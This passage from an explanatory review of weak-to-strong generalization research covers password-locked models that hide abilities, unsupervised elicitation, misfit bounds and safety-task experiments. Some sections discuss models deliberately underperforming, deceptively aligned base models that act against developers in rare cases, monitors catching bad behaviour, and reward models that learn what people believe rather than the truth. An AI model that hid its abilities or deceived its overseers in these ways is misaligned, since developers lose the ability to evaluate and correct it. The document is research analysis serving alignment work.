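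In the most extreme test, the researchers made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every question that gave its verdict and asked what the model thought. With naive finetuning, average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

The extra sentence did not remove anything the strong model had learned in pretraining; it only made copying the supervisor easier than answering the question. Weak labels therefore elicit an ability only if the correct answers are easier for the student to fit than the supervisor's labels. A future model that is good at predicting people would still have to infer a human supervisor's judgment, with some error, so the 0.002 is a worst case. But the result shows that the PGRs in the main experiments depend on how badly large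 models predict small ones.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments the researchers had to infer what the strong model knew beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's performance with the password is then a ceiling it can certainly reach. They finetuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

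On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the models' hidden performance. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, required a few hundred. Performance on a task that involved explaining bugs in code also improved quickly, but it stayed well below the ceiling.

They also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. As is typical in weak-to-strong experiments, the unlocked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password. More demonstrations did not help. The shortfall can't be due to missing ability, because the researchers had put the ability there. So in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, a student that falls short of the ceiling may well have more ability than it shows.

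Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for such capabilities by finetuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and such weak demonstrations may not bring out the full ability.

The locked models also behaved differently from the chess models. Finetuning them on math problems of one difficulty level restored their performance on the other levels too. This is some evidence that the chess models had no hidden skill at hard puzzles, since a hidden skill would have come back. But the researchers had first trained the locked models to do the task well, so the skill may have been unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by finetuning. Abilities that arise on their own in pretraining could be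 even harder to bring out.

### Pretraining leakage and the meaning of the ceiling

Even a clear case of elicitation might not carry over to superhuman models. Burns and colleagues worry about "pretraining leakage." Questions similar to those in SciQ almost certainly appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, for example on internet forums, along with answers from people who know the subject. The strong model has therefore seen the task done at the level the experiment tests. But nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. It might gain superhuman abilities in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning, and those abilities might be harder to elicit.

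Leakage is compatible with the elicitation account, since a model that saw an answer in pretraining already had it. But leakage limits what the account can predict. The researchers suspect that it helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt invites the model to continue a familiar kind of text. If so, the strong five-shot results are the least informative about superhuman abilities. The DINO experiment avoids this problem, but it only tests classifying photographs.

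Another objection is that PGR's ceiling may be too high. PGR uses a model finetuned on ground truth to measure the strong model's latent ability, but thousands of correct labels can also teach the model something new. If they do, weak supervision could elicit everything the strong model could already do and PGR would still be well below 1. For the largest models, prompting with five examples came close to full finetuning on many language tasks, so the ceiling probably consists mostly of latent ability. For smaller models, finetuning did far better, either because it taught them something or because prompting failed to elicit abilities they already had. The problem may be worst in reward modelling, where the labels record the preferences of particular people following particular instructions, which a model could not have learned in full from pretraining. This could explain part of the low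 PGR on that task, though nobody has measured how much.

The supervisor can teach as well. It trained on ground truth, so its labels may contain correct information that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes such complementary knowledge as a source of weak-to-strong gains and tests the idea with a measure of how similar two models are. For yes-or-no answers, the measure works as follows:

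similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is the overlap the two models would have at their accuracies if their errors were independent. For models that are right 70% and 80% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If the observed overlap is 81%, the similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.5.

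Gains were larger between dissimilar models across 12 pairs. The paper therefore argues that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student that combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's could beat a model trained on ground truth. Differences between the tasks may explain the larger gains instead, but the argument points to a gap in the elicitation account, since a student can be better than its supervisor overall and still learn from it on questions where the supervisor knows more.

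### Elicitation without a supervisor

If the strong model already has the ability, it may not need a supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training data. They describe ICM as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

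ICM looks for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to this example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when every label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The weight α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

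There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples involved and keeps the one with the highest score.
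4. It accepts the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for large drops and less often as the search goes on.

The search can correct a bad start because it can return to earlier examples. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately. Most of the method's performance comes from mutual predictability, but the consistency check matters too. Without it, on one of the tasks, the method almost always gave every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

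Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model judged whether a solution was correct. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, the model judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it had to identify which of two blog posts had a male author, a task people find difficult. CCS is an older unsupervised method that fits a probe using logical consistency alone.

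| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | not reported |

With a carefully written prompt and no examples, the same models had scored about 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA, which is close to guessing. On TruthfulQA, the model went from 60% to about 91% without being told any answers. The researchers write that they first thought the results were "too good to be true". They reran the experiments on copies of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

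The blog-post test comes closest to the situation weak-to-strong research is about, because its weak supervisors were people. Five annotators labeled 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs correctly. Prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability, but ICM did almost as well as correct labels. So a model may do better without human labels when those labels are only slightly more accurate than guessing.

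Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's, as they would if these models were simply robust to wrong labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better. This seems to contradict the 2023 experiments, in which random errors were the least harmful kind. The difference is probably due to the amount of data. Random errors cancel out over thousands of examples, but this comparison used prompts, which hold at most a few hundred. With so few examples, it may help more that the labels fit together in a pattern the model has already learned.

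ICM fails when the model has no information about what people want. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, and they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model could surely have spotted the word "sun", but nothing indicated that it should judge the poems that way. Even a poor supervisor could have supplied that information. ICM needed no supervisor on the tasks where it succeeded because a short description, such as "more helpful and harmless", was enough to pick out a concept the model already had. People still chose that description, and Wen and colleagues say that people would also have to check whether the model interprets it as intended.

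They also tried the method at production scale. They used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, finetuned a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet on these labels to make a reward model, and used that reward model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model finetuned on Anthropic's human labels. On average the two assistants scored about the same, with the first ahead on chat and safety and behind on math and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't measure which assistant people would have preferred.

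The reward model results show a limit of unsupervised elicitation. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on 5,000 human-labelled pairs gave higher average accuracy than ICM. On two especially hard test sets, one of chat and one of math, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that good external labels can take a model beyond its latent capabilities, while ICM can't. If they are right, the model learned something new from the human labels, and the objection to the ceiling depends on that being possible.

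Leakage is a concern here too, since Llama's pretraining data is not public. The researchers argue that it is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did so badly with a plain prompt. That argument is weak, because their own main finding is that a model can do badly with a plain prompt and still have the ability to answer correctly. Their case is stronger for the Claude experiment, whose training data was not in the pretraining set. This rules out memorized answers but not broader leakage, since any large collection of human writing contains many judgments about what is helpful or harmful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper about ICM and related methods, similarly calls such methods semi-supervised if one counts the full training pipeline. Much of the supervision happened earlier, when the model was trained on human text.

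### What the early experiments should have measured

Leike (2024) places weak-to-strong training within a broader programme in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. He asks how to "fully elicit" a model's capabilities on yes-or-no judgements for which nobody has the correct labels, such as whether an agent harmed someone during a long task. He reviews several experiments from his time at OpenAI, partly to show what the team should have measured.

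The weak-to-strong experiments at least compared students with a ceiling, but the encouraging results came from language tasks that Leike says he does not care much about. Students gained little on reward modelling, the task that mattered to him. In another project, the team trained a model to criticize code. People found its critiques more helpful, and it missed fewer of the bugs the researchers had planted. But the results were too noisy to show whether the critiques helped people judge code correctly, which was the main question.

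A third project trained a model to solve math problems in a way that a smaller model could check. People also became better at judging its solutions, but the model solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike uses ordinary reinforcement learning as his standard for what the model could do, so he makes this last claim on the condition that such training had not taught the model much that was new. The same doubt applies to the ceiling in PGR.

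Leike would like to run all such methods on the same tasks and measure how far each is from full elicitation. Where there is no ground truth, he suggests deliberately introducing a flaw into a model's response. The experimenters may not know how good the original was, but they know the altered version is probably worse, so they can test whether a method picks it out. A harder version trains models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. Leike warns that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that making them natural is difficult. A method could learn to detect planted flaws without getting better at finding the mistakes models make on their own.

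He also asks whether a model that does less than it can is dangerous, or whether only deceptive models are. He answers with what he calls a bold claim, that solving elicitation would go a long way toward solving deception. Developers use models to score and monitor other models, so a monitor that uses its full ability will catch more bad behaviour, provided that detecting it is easier than producing it. A model that puts all its capacity into its task has none left for plotting. Developers who are good at elicitation could also deliberately train a model to deceive and see whether their defences catch it.

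The argument about monitors is the strongest of these because it requires only that elicitation works on the monitor. The argument about capacity assumes that a deceptive model would visibly underperform. Leike concedes that a model could work properly nearly all the time and act against its developers only in rare cases, though he thinks it would still have to use some capacity to decide when.

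## What the mathematics says about where the gain comes from

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero, so any gain must come from failing to fit the weak labels, even though training only improves that fit. Theorists' explanations of how this failure can help differ in how much the student must already have learned, so they bear on whether the gain is elicitation.

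### Mistakes the student cannot express

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks whose answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. It measures the distance between two models by the mean squared difference between their predictions. The strong model turns each example into a list of features, which stay fixed during finetuning. Finetuning selects the student from a permitted set of functions of those features, choosing the one closest to the supervisor's predictions.

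The result needs two assumptions. The set must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it, in any proportions, is also in it. Weighted sums of the features form such a set, so this covers the common practice of training only a network's last layer. The correct function must also belong to the set. Then:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

The student's and supervisor's errors are both measured against ground truth. The disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit, is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

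In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the functions. The truth T is in the set, and the supervisor W may lie outside it. The student S is the point in the set nearest to W.

1. Draw a straight line from S to T. Because the set is convex, every point on the line belongs to it.
2. No point on the line is closer to W than S is, since S is the nearest point in the whole set.
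3. The angle at S, between the lines to W and to T, is therefore at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from S toward T would also be a step toward W.
4. By Pythagoras, a right angle at S would give WT² = WS² + ST², and a wider angle makes WT² larger still.
5. WT² is the supervisor's error, WS² is the disagreement and ST² is the student's error, so rearranging gives the bound.

When the set contains all weighted sums of the features, the line can also continue past S, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues found that the two were almost exactly equal in experiments with artificial data.

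The gain is thus the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features cannot reproduce. The student inherits in full any mistake it can express as a weighted sum of its features. If its features include all those of the supervisor, it gains nothing, which fits the 2023 test in which a student able to copy its supervisor barely improved on it. In this model, a strong student is one whose features represent the truth well and the supervisor's errors poorly.

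The assumption that the correct function lies in the set is the mathematical version of the elicitation premise. It means that some simple combination of what the strong model already represents gives the right answer everywhere. The bound shows how much a student gains if the premise holds, but it is not evidence that the premise holds for a real model.

### When the assumptions fail

If the truth lies outside the set, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of ε, the lowest error the strong model could reach with correct labels. Training on a limited number of examples adds terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving those terms takes sixteen times as many examples.

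Charikar and colleagues produced a more serious failure by swapping the two models, so that the one with good features supervised the one with poor features. The student's loss in accuracy now roughly equaled its disagreement with the supervisor, which made the plot of gain against disagreement a mirror image of the original. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks very little data for learning features, because the eight-layer network, nominally the strong one, learned worse features than the two-layer network.

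A developer cannot measure progress by disagreement alone, even though it is the only quantity in the bound that can be measured without ground truth. A large disagreement can mean a large gain or a large loss, and telling them apart requires knowing whether the student's features suit the task.

Results on real molecules fell between these extremes. Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a network pretrained on chemical structures, as the strong model, with eight smaller networks as supervisors. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was lower than the student's actual error in all eight cases. For one supervisor, the difference was 0.90, while the student's error was 1.07. The extra terms are therefore too large to ignore. The difference was still useful for choosing among students, since the student with the lowest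 difference also had the lowest actual error on Lipop and one other dataset, though not on a third. Choosing this way requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's error.

Most finetuning of language models also violates the convexity assumption, because the models reachable by adjusting a whole network do not form a convex set. Charikar and colleagues tried three simple non-convex sets, and the gain still closely matched the disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) weakens the assumption by letting the student be a blend of k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. It also extends the bound to the cross-entropy loss used in classification. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends it similarly, using a related measure of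 the distance between probabilities.

In the original theorem, every departure from the supervisor counts as movement toward the truth, so it does not matter what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. But the kind of mistake mattered a great deal in the 2023 classification tests, where equally accurate labels produced very different students. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not capture this.

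### Mistakes that would spoil similar answers

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain by how examples resemble one another. The student can be more accurate than the labels it trained on, which they call pseudolabel correction. Because their supervisor may decline to answer, they also explain how the student can do well on kinds of examples the supervisor never labels, which they call coverage expansion.

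Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule for judging film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives it no label. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by using only those two words, and it gains nothing. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text.

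Suppose a review complains of "an incredible waste of two hours". The rule wrongly labels it positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", as negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike gives both the same label, so if it copies the mistake, it gets the paraphrase wrong too, despite its correct training label. When mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, copying the mistakes raises the training loss.

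Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound for each class separately, for instance for all negative reviews that received a label. For a student that fits the labels reasonably well and always gives neighbours the same answer, it simplifies to:

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and the disagreement is the share of examples on which the student's prediction differs from the weak label. The number c measures how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones. Roughly, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0 the bound is trivial, since it is just the sum of α and the disagreement. With α = 0.20, c = 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.11.

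Disagreement raises this bound, although it lowered the one from Charikar and colleagues. A consistent student has to disagree with some of the wrong labels, and c accounts for that. Any further disagreement could be a new mistake, because nothing here guarantees that every disagreement corrects one of the supervisor's errors.

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities on IMDb film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours. For the student's errors, they report the worst of five training runs.

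| Reviews labelled by the rule | Wrong weak labels | c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the supervisor on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student misclassified about 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. This is a real test of the theory because the results could have contradicted it, though it covers only one kind of student on one dataset. A developer without ground truth could not repeat the test, because measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong.

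*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces the connection to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

This is elicitation in a weaker sense than Burns and colleagues had in mind. The SentenceBERT student needed to have learned which texts mean nearly the same thing, so that the labels could spread from one text to the next, but it did not need an existing concept of a positive review. The word-counting student had not learned which texts are similar in meaning, and it gained nothing from the same labels.

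### Finding a direction in a known subspace

The theorems so far do not model how the student's features change during training, although Burns and colleagues found that finetuning the whole network works better than training a classifier on fixed features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* models how weak labels could change the features.

The paper treats a prompt and its response as a list of d numbers, x, and assumes that the true reward is a sum over K tasks:

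r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each task depends on a single direction θ_k. The product θ_k·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and r_k is a curve applied to that sum. Pretraining has taught the strong model a smaller subspace for each task, with s dimensions instead of d, that contains the right direction. The strong model does not yet know the direction itself. The weak model is a small network that specializes in one task and whose neurons already point almost exactly in that task's direction. Training repeats four steps:

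1. The strong model produces an input, which nearly always lies in the target task's subspace.
2. The weak model gives it a score z. The algorithm limits z to a small range and replaces it with z·exp(z).
3. The algorithm turns the strong model's neurons so that its output rises on inputs with high scores and falls on inputs with low ones.
4. It rescales every neuron's weights to length 1.

The replacement in step 2 is necessary because the paper studies targets with no linear or quadratic trend to reveal their direction. Multiplying z by exp(z) adds a z² term, which brings out a quadratic trend that the original score lacked.

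The main theorem is that, after a number of steps on the order of s^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed fraction of the target task's neurons point almost exactly in the right direction. The number of steps depends on the size of the subspace and not on d, which makes precise the claim that prior knowledge helps a model learn more from weak labels. A second result is that neurons serving other tasks keep their directions if those tasks have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the reward. Ordinary supervised finetuning from the same starting point can instead turn neurons for similar tasks toward the target, so that the model loses what they represented.

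The only experiments use artificial data, with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, target neurons with a favourable start had a cosine of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is an exact match. The other task's neurons kept a cosine of about 1.0 with their own direction. With ordinary finetuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had reached a cosine of about 0.8 with the target's direction.

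Ordinary finetuning in the experiment uses the true function for the target task, but its inputs come from the whole d-dimensional space, while the weak-to-strong algorithm queries its supervisor almost entirely within the right subspace. Much of the algorithm's advantage therefore comes from querying the right inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak labels themselves. The paper also acknowledges that other finetuning methods could probably avoid the forgetting.

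More importantly, the theorem does not show the student beating its supervisor at the target task. The accuracy it guarantees is limited by the weak model's errors. The paper counts the student as surpassing the weak model because it learns the target task while keeping other abilities that the weak model never had. This is useful, but a student could do it with a PGR of zero. The theorem explains how weak labels can single out one direction within what a model already knows, but it does not explain the extra accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured.

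### Gains without any pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can beat its teacher without any pretrained knowledge. Both models are two-layer networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second is trained. The teacher has few units and learns the true function as well as its size allows. The student trains only on the teacher's labels, and its advantage is that it has many more units.

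Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how this happens in nearly the same set-up. They decompose the teacher's labels into patterns ranging from simple to intricate. By time t, a very wide student has learned this fraction of each pattern:

1 − e^(−ψt)

The number ψ is larger for simpler patterns, so the student learns them sooner. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth is simple and the teacher's mistakes are mostly complex, a student that stops early learns the truth without most of the mistakes. If it trains forever, it reproduces the teacher exactly, which agrees with the overfitting in the 2023 experiments.

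If errors are scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error can at best be roughly the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could train a student with an error of around 0.0001. Medvedev and colleagues proved this limit, and Oliveira and Paquette show when a student reaches it. Their formulas are approximations that match simulations closely, though the results for standard networks also depend on an assumption they have not proved. The gain is smaller for some targets that mix simple and intricate patterns, because the patterns require training to stop at different times. The student also only rescales what is in the teacher's labels, so it cannot learn a pattern that is missing from them.

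Early stopping is one way to keep the student from fitting its labels too closely, and a penalty on large weights is another. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, with such a penalty, the student's error can follow a better scaling law than the teacher's, meaning it falls faster as resources grow. According to the paper, this does not hold for linear regression without the penalty. Wu and Sahai (2024) prove that, in a stylized classification problem, a strong student can succeed even when the weak labels become hardly better than random guesses.

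These proofs establish that a random-feature student can show a gain even though it has no information about its task before training. It has a built-in tendency to learn simple patterns first, but that tendency is the same for every task. A positive PGR alone therefore does not show that the student had latent knowledge. The case for elicitation in language models has to come from other evidence, such as the prompting and probing experiments.

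Which explanation is right also matters because the random-feature mechanism removes only some kinds of mistakes. By the formula above, a student learns a simple mistake as quickly as a simple truth, so it would pick up a human supervisor's simple, consistent misconception no matter how early training stopped. A student that already had the correct knowledge might not adopt the misconception.

Pretraining may still be essential for harder tasks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that, like the one in the feature-elicitation paper, depends on one direction and shows no linear or quadratic trend. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, a network that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. In the paper's model, pretraining finds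 the main direction in which the data vary. If this direction is close enough to the target, training on the weak labels moves the student closer, until the supervisor's bias stops its progress. The proof requires the student to start within a small angle of the target, with a limit between about 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the curve, but in simulations the student could start up to about 50 degrees away.

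Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of pretraining. They trained each copy on labels from a supervisor model with about a billion parameters, then measured how well the trained copy predicted preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest copies generally failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and accuracy then levelled off as pretraining continued.

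The design favours this result because the researchers froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top, so an early copy had few useful features and could not learn more. A linear probe's accuracy predicted which copies would succeed, which is unsurprising because the student was itself a linear classifier on the same features. The experiment is good evidence that students of this kind depend on features from pretraining, but it does not establish that every weak-to-strong gain does. The researchers call pretraining fundamentally necessary in their conclusion, but elsewhere they accept the proofs for untrained networks and limit their claim to language models.

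### Any target will do

None of these theorems depends on what the task is about. Charikar and colleagues require only that the correct function lie in or near the student's set of functions, and Lang and colleagues allow any fixed assignment of examples to classes. The target in the random-feature proofs is a mathematical pattern with no meaning attached. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that its target task might be an alignment criterion, but no step of the proof uses this. The paper's guarantee that other abilities survive training would apply to dangerous abilities as well as useful ones.

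The misfit bound holds whether the labels reward harmlessness or harm. Suppose the task is to score responses for harmlessness from 0 to 1, and the student is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Replacing every weak label w with 1 − w makes the labels reward harm, and the student that best fits them gives each response 1 minus its old score. Measured against the reversed target, the supervisor's error is still 0.30, the disagreement is still 0.10 and the student's error is still at most 0.20. A developer who used the two students as reward models would push one assistant toward harmless responses and the other toward harmful ones, with the same error bound for both students. Yao and colleagues write in their impact statement that a malicious weak supervisor could in theory use such techniques to amplify undesirable behaviour.

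Even with a well-meaning supervisor, the bound does not determine which of several targets the student learns, because the proof holds for every function in the student's set. Suppose the set contains both the truth and what people would believe, as in the problem of the diamond and the camera. The supervisor's error is 0.30 against the truth and 0.12 against the belief, and the disagreement between student and supervisor is again 0.10. If the student is a weighted sum of features, its error is then exactly 0.20 against the truth and 0.02 against the belief. The student is closer to the truth than its supervisor, with a PGR of one third, but it is also very nearly a human simulator.

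## Experiments in which the task is a safety judgement

The theorems hold for any target, and most of the 2023 tasks, such as science questions and chess puzzles, had little to do with safety. Researchers hoped the method would carry over to judgements about harm and honesty, and others have since tested it on some of these directly. Success would give a developer a model that recognizes danger better but might not behave more safely.

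### What the elicited judgements are for

Burns and colleagues list four abilities that would be worth eliciting from a superhuman model:

- Safety: does an AI system's behaviour endanger people's lives or well-being?
- Honesty: is a given statement true or false?
- Instruction following: does the system's behaviour faithfully follow the user's instructions?
- Code security: does a piece of code contain serious vulnerabilities or back doors, and is it safe to run?

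All four questions are about something the model is shown, not about how the model itself behaves. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, and truthfulness as whether its reports are true. By that definition, a model could classify every statement in the honesty item correctly and still be dishonest with its users.

Burns and colleagues describe a range of uses for these abilities. Ideally, an elicited judgement would be robust enough to serve as a reward model, so that developers could safely train another system to score highly on it. At the other extreme, people could use the model as an oracle and question it by hand. The researchers think even an imperfect oracle might help people find a more robust solution. They would also like to elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree. For example, a model that labels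 a program safe to run should also label as false the claim that it contains a back door. A model that only predicts what people believe could still pass such checks, because mistaken beliefs can be consistent with one another.

The larger plan comes from Leike and Sutskever (2023) and has four steps:

1. Developers build a model capable enough to automate machine learning research, including research on alignment.
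2. They align this model well enough to do that work safely and productively, using weak-to-strong training or other methods that scale well.
3. They check the result, for instance by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by studying the model's internal workings.
4. They spend a large amount of compute on having the model work out how to align far more capable systems.

Weak-to-strong training belongs to the second step. It would have to work on the first model that can do alignment research, which would then help align its successors. Burns and colleagues expect even this first model to be superhuman in some important ways, so they doubt that ordinary human feedback would be enough.

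They name six assumptions behind the plan, which they say do not necessarily hold by default. The most basic is that base models are not deceptively aligned, meaning they do not pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate with their developers. If this assumption holds, the base model is a safe source of knowledge that developers can use to build an aligned system, possibly one that acts on its own. If it is false, developers have to use the weak labels to elicit honest judgements from a model that has a reason to give false ones.

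Another assumption is that the elicited concepts will survive optimization, or that aligning the model will take little optimization. The concepts must be natural enough to the model for weak labels to bring them out, and must extend to hard cases in a way that people would endorse if they understood as much as the model does. Progress must also be gradual enough for people to use moderately superhuman models before much stronger ones arrive. Those models must be good enough to solve alignment, perhaps with a gap of no more than four orders of magnitude in effective compute between supervisor and student. Finally, developers must be able to avoid catastrophe without first settling deep philosophical questions about human values.

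A weak-to-strong experiment can't establish how gradual progress will be or what goals future base models will have. It could test whether an elicited concept survives optimization, but the 2023 experiments stopped after training reward models, which recovered little of the performance gap between weak and strong models.

### Recognizing unsafe prompts

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, object that earlier experiments used classification tasks unlike the practical work of alignment. They tested small, older models on three tasks chosen to be closer to that work.

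In the safety task, a model classified prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on a dataset of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. In the toxicity task, GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued text from the web, and Perspective API, an automated tool, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The training data contained only prompts and continuations that scored below 0.5.

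| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Safety, with several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The toxicity figure in the last column follows from the paper's formula, whereas Ye and colleagues print 0.373, the share of the gap that the student did not recover. Voting raised the student's score by only 0.004, though they describe the improvement as significant. The supervisor's score rose slightly more, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell.

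In the legal task, the model had to judge whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a user's question. The student again beat its supervisor, but this task tests reading comprehension more than safety. Two of the three tasks are also yes-or-no classifications, the format that Ye and colleagues had set out to move beyond.

The safety classifier may not have learned to recognize danger. The unsafe prompts came from two existing collections, while ChatGPT wrote safe prompts to make up for a shortage. Many of the published examples begin with phrases such as "Discuss the significance of". A model could separate the two groups partly by style, and so do well on the test without learning much about harm.

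Ye and colleagues also show the models' responses to a few prompts, including one that asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. The ceiling model declined to answer because the request might be unsafe. The supervisor wrote that it was grateful to its parents, and the student wrote that it had nobody to thank. Neither recognized the prompt as unsafe or gave a usable answer, so at this scale it is hard to tell unsafe behavior from incompetence.

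The toxicity task is the most informative of the three because it measures what the model writes instead of what it can recognize. But the results do not include the larger model's toxicity before finetuning, so finetuning may not account for all of the improvement. The student's sample continuations are also barely coherent, so its low toxicity score is little evidence of whether a more capable model would be harmless.

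### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Another approach is to keep the task the same and measure some other property of the trained model. *Generalizing Trust* tests whether a student is fairer, more robust or more private than its supervisor. In the main experiments, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million.

For fairness, the models used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers measured unfairness as the difference between how often the models predicted this for men and for women. For robustness, the models classified text rewritten in an unfamiliar style, such as Shakespearean English, or altered to fool them. For privacy, the models trained on emails from Enron, and the researchers measured how much of that text an attacker could extract.

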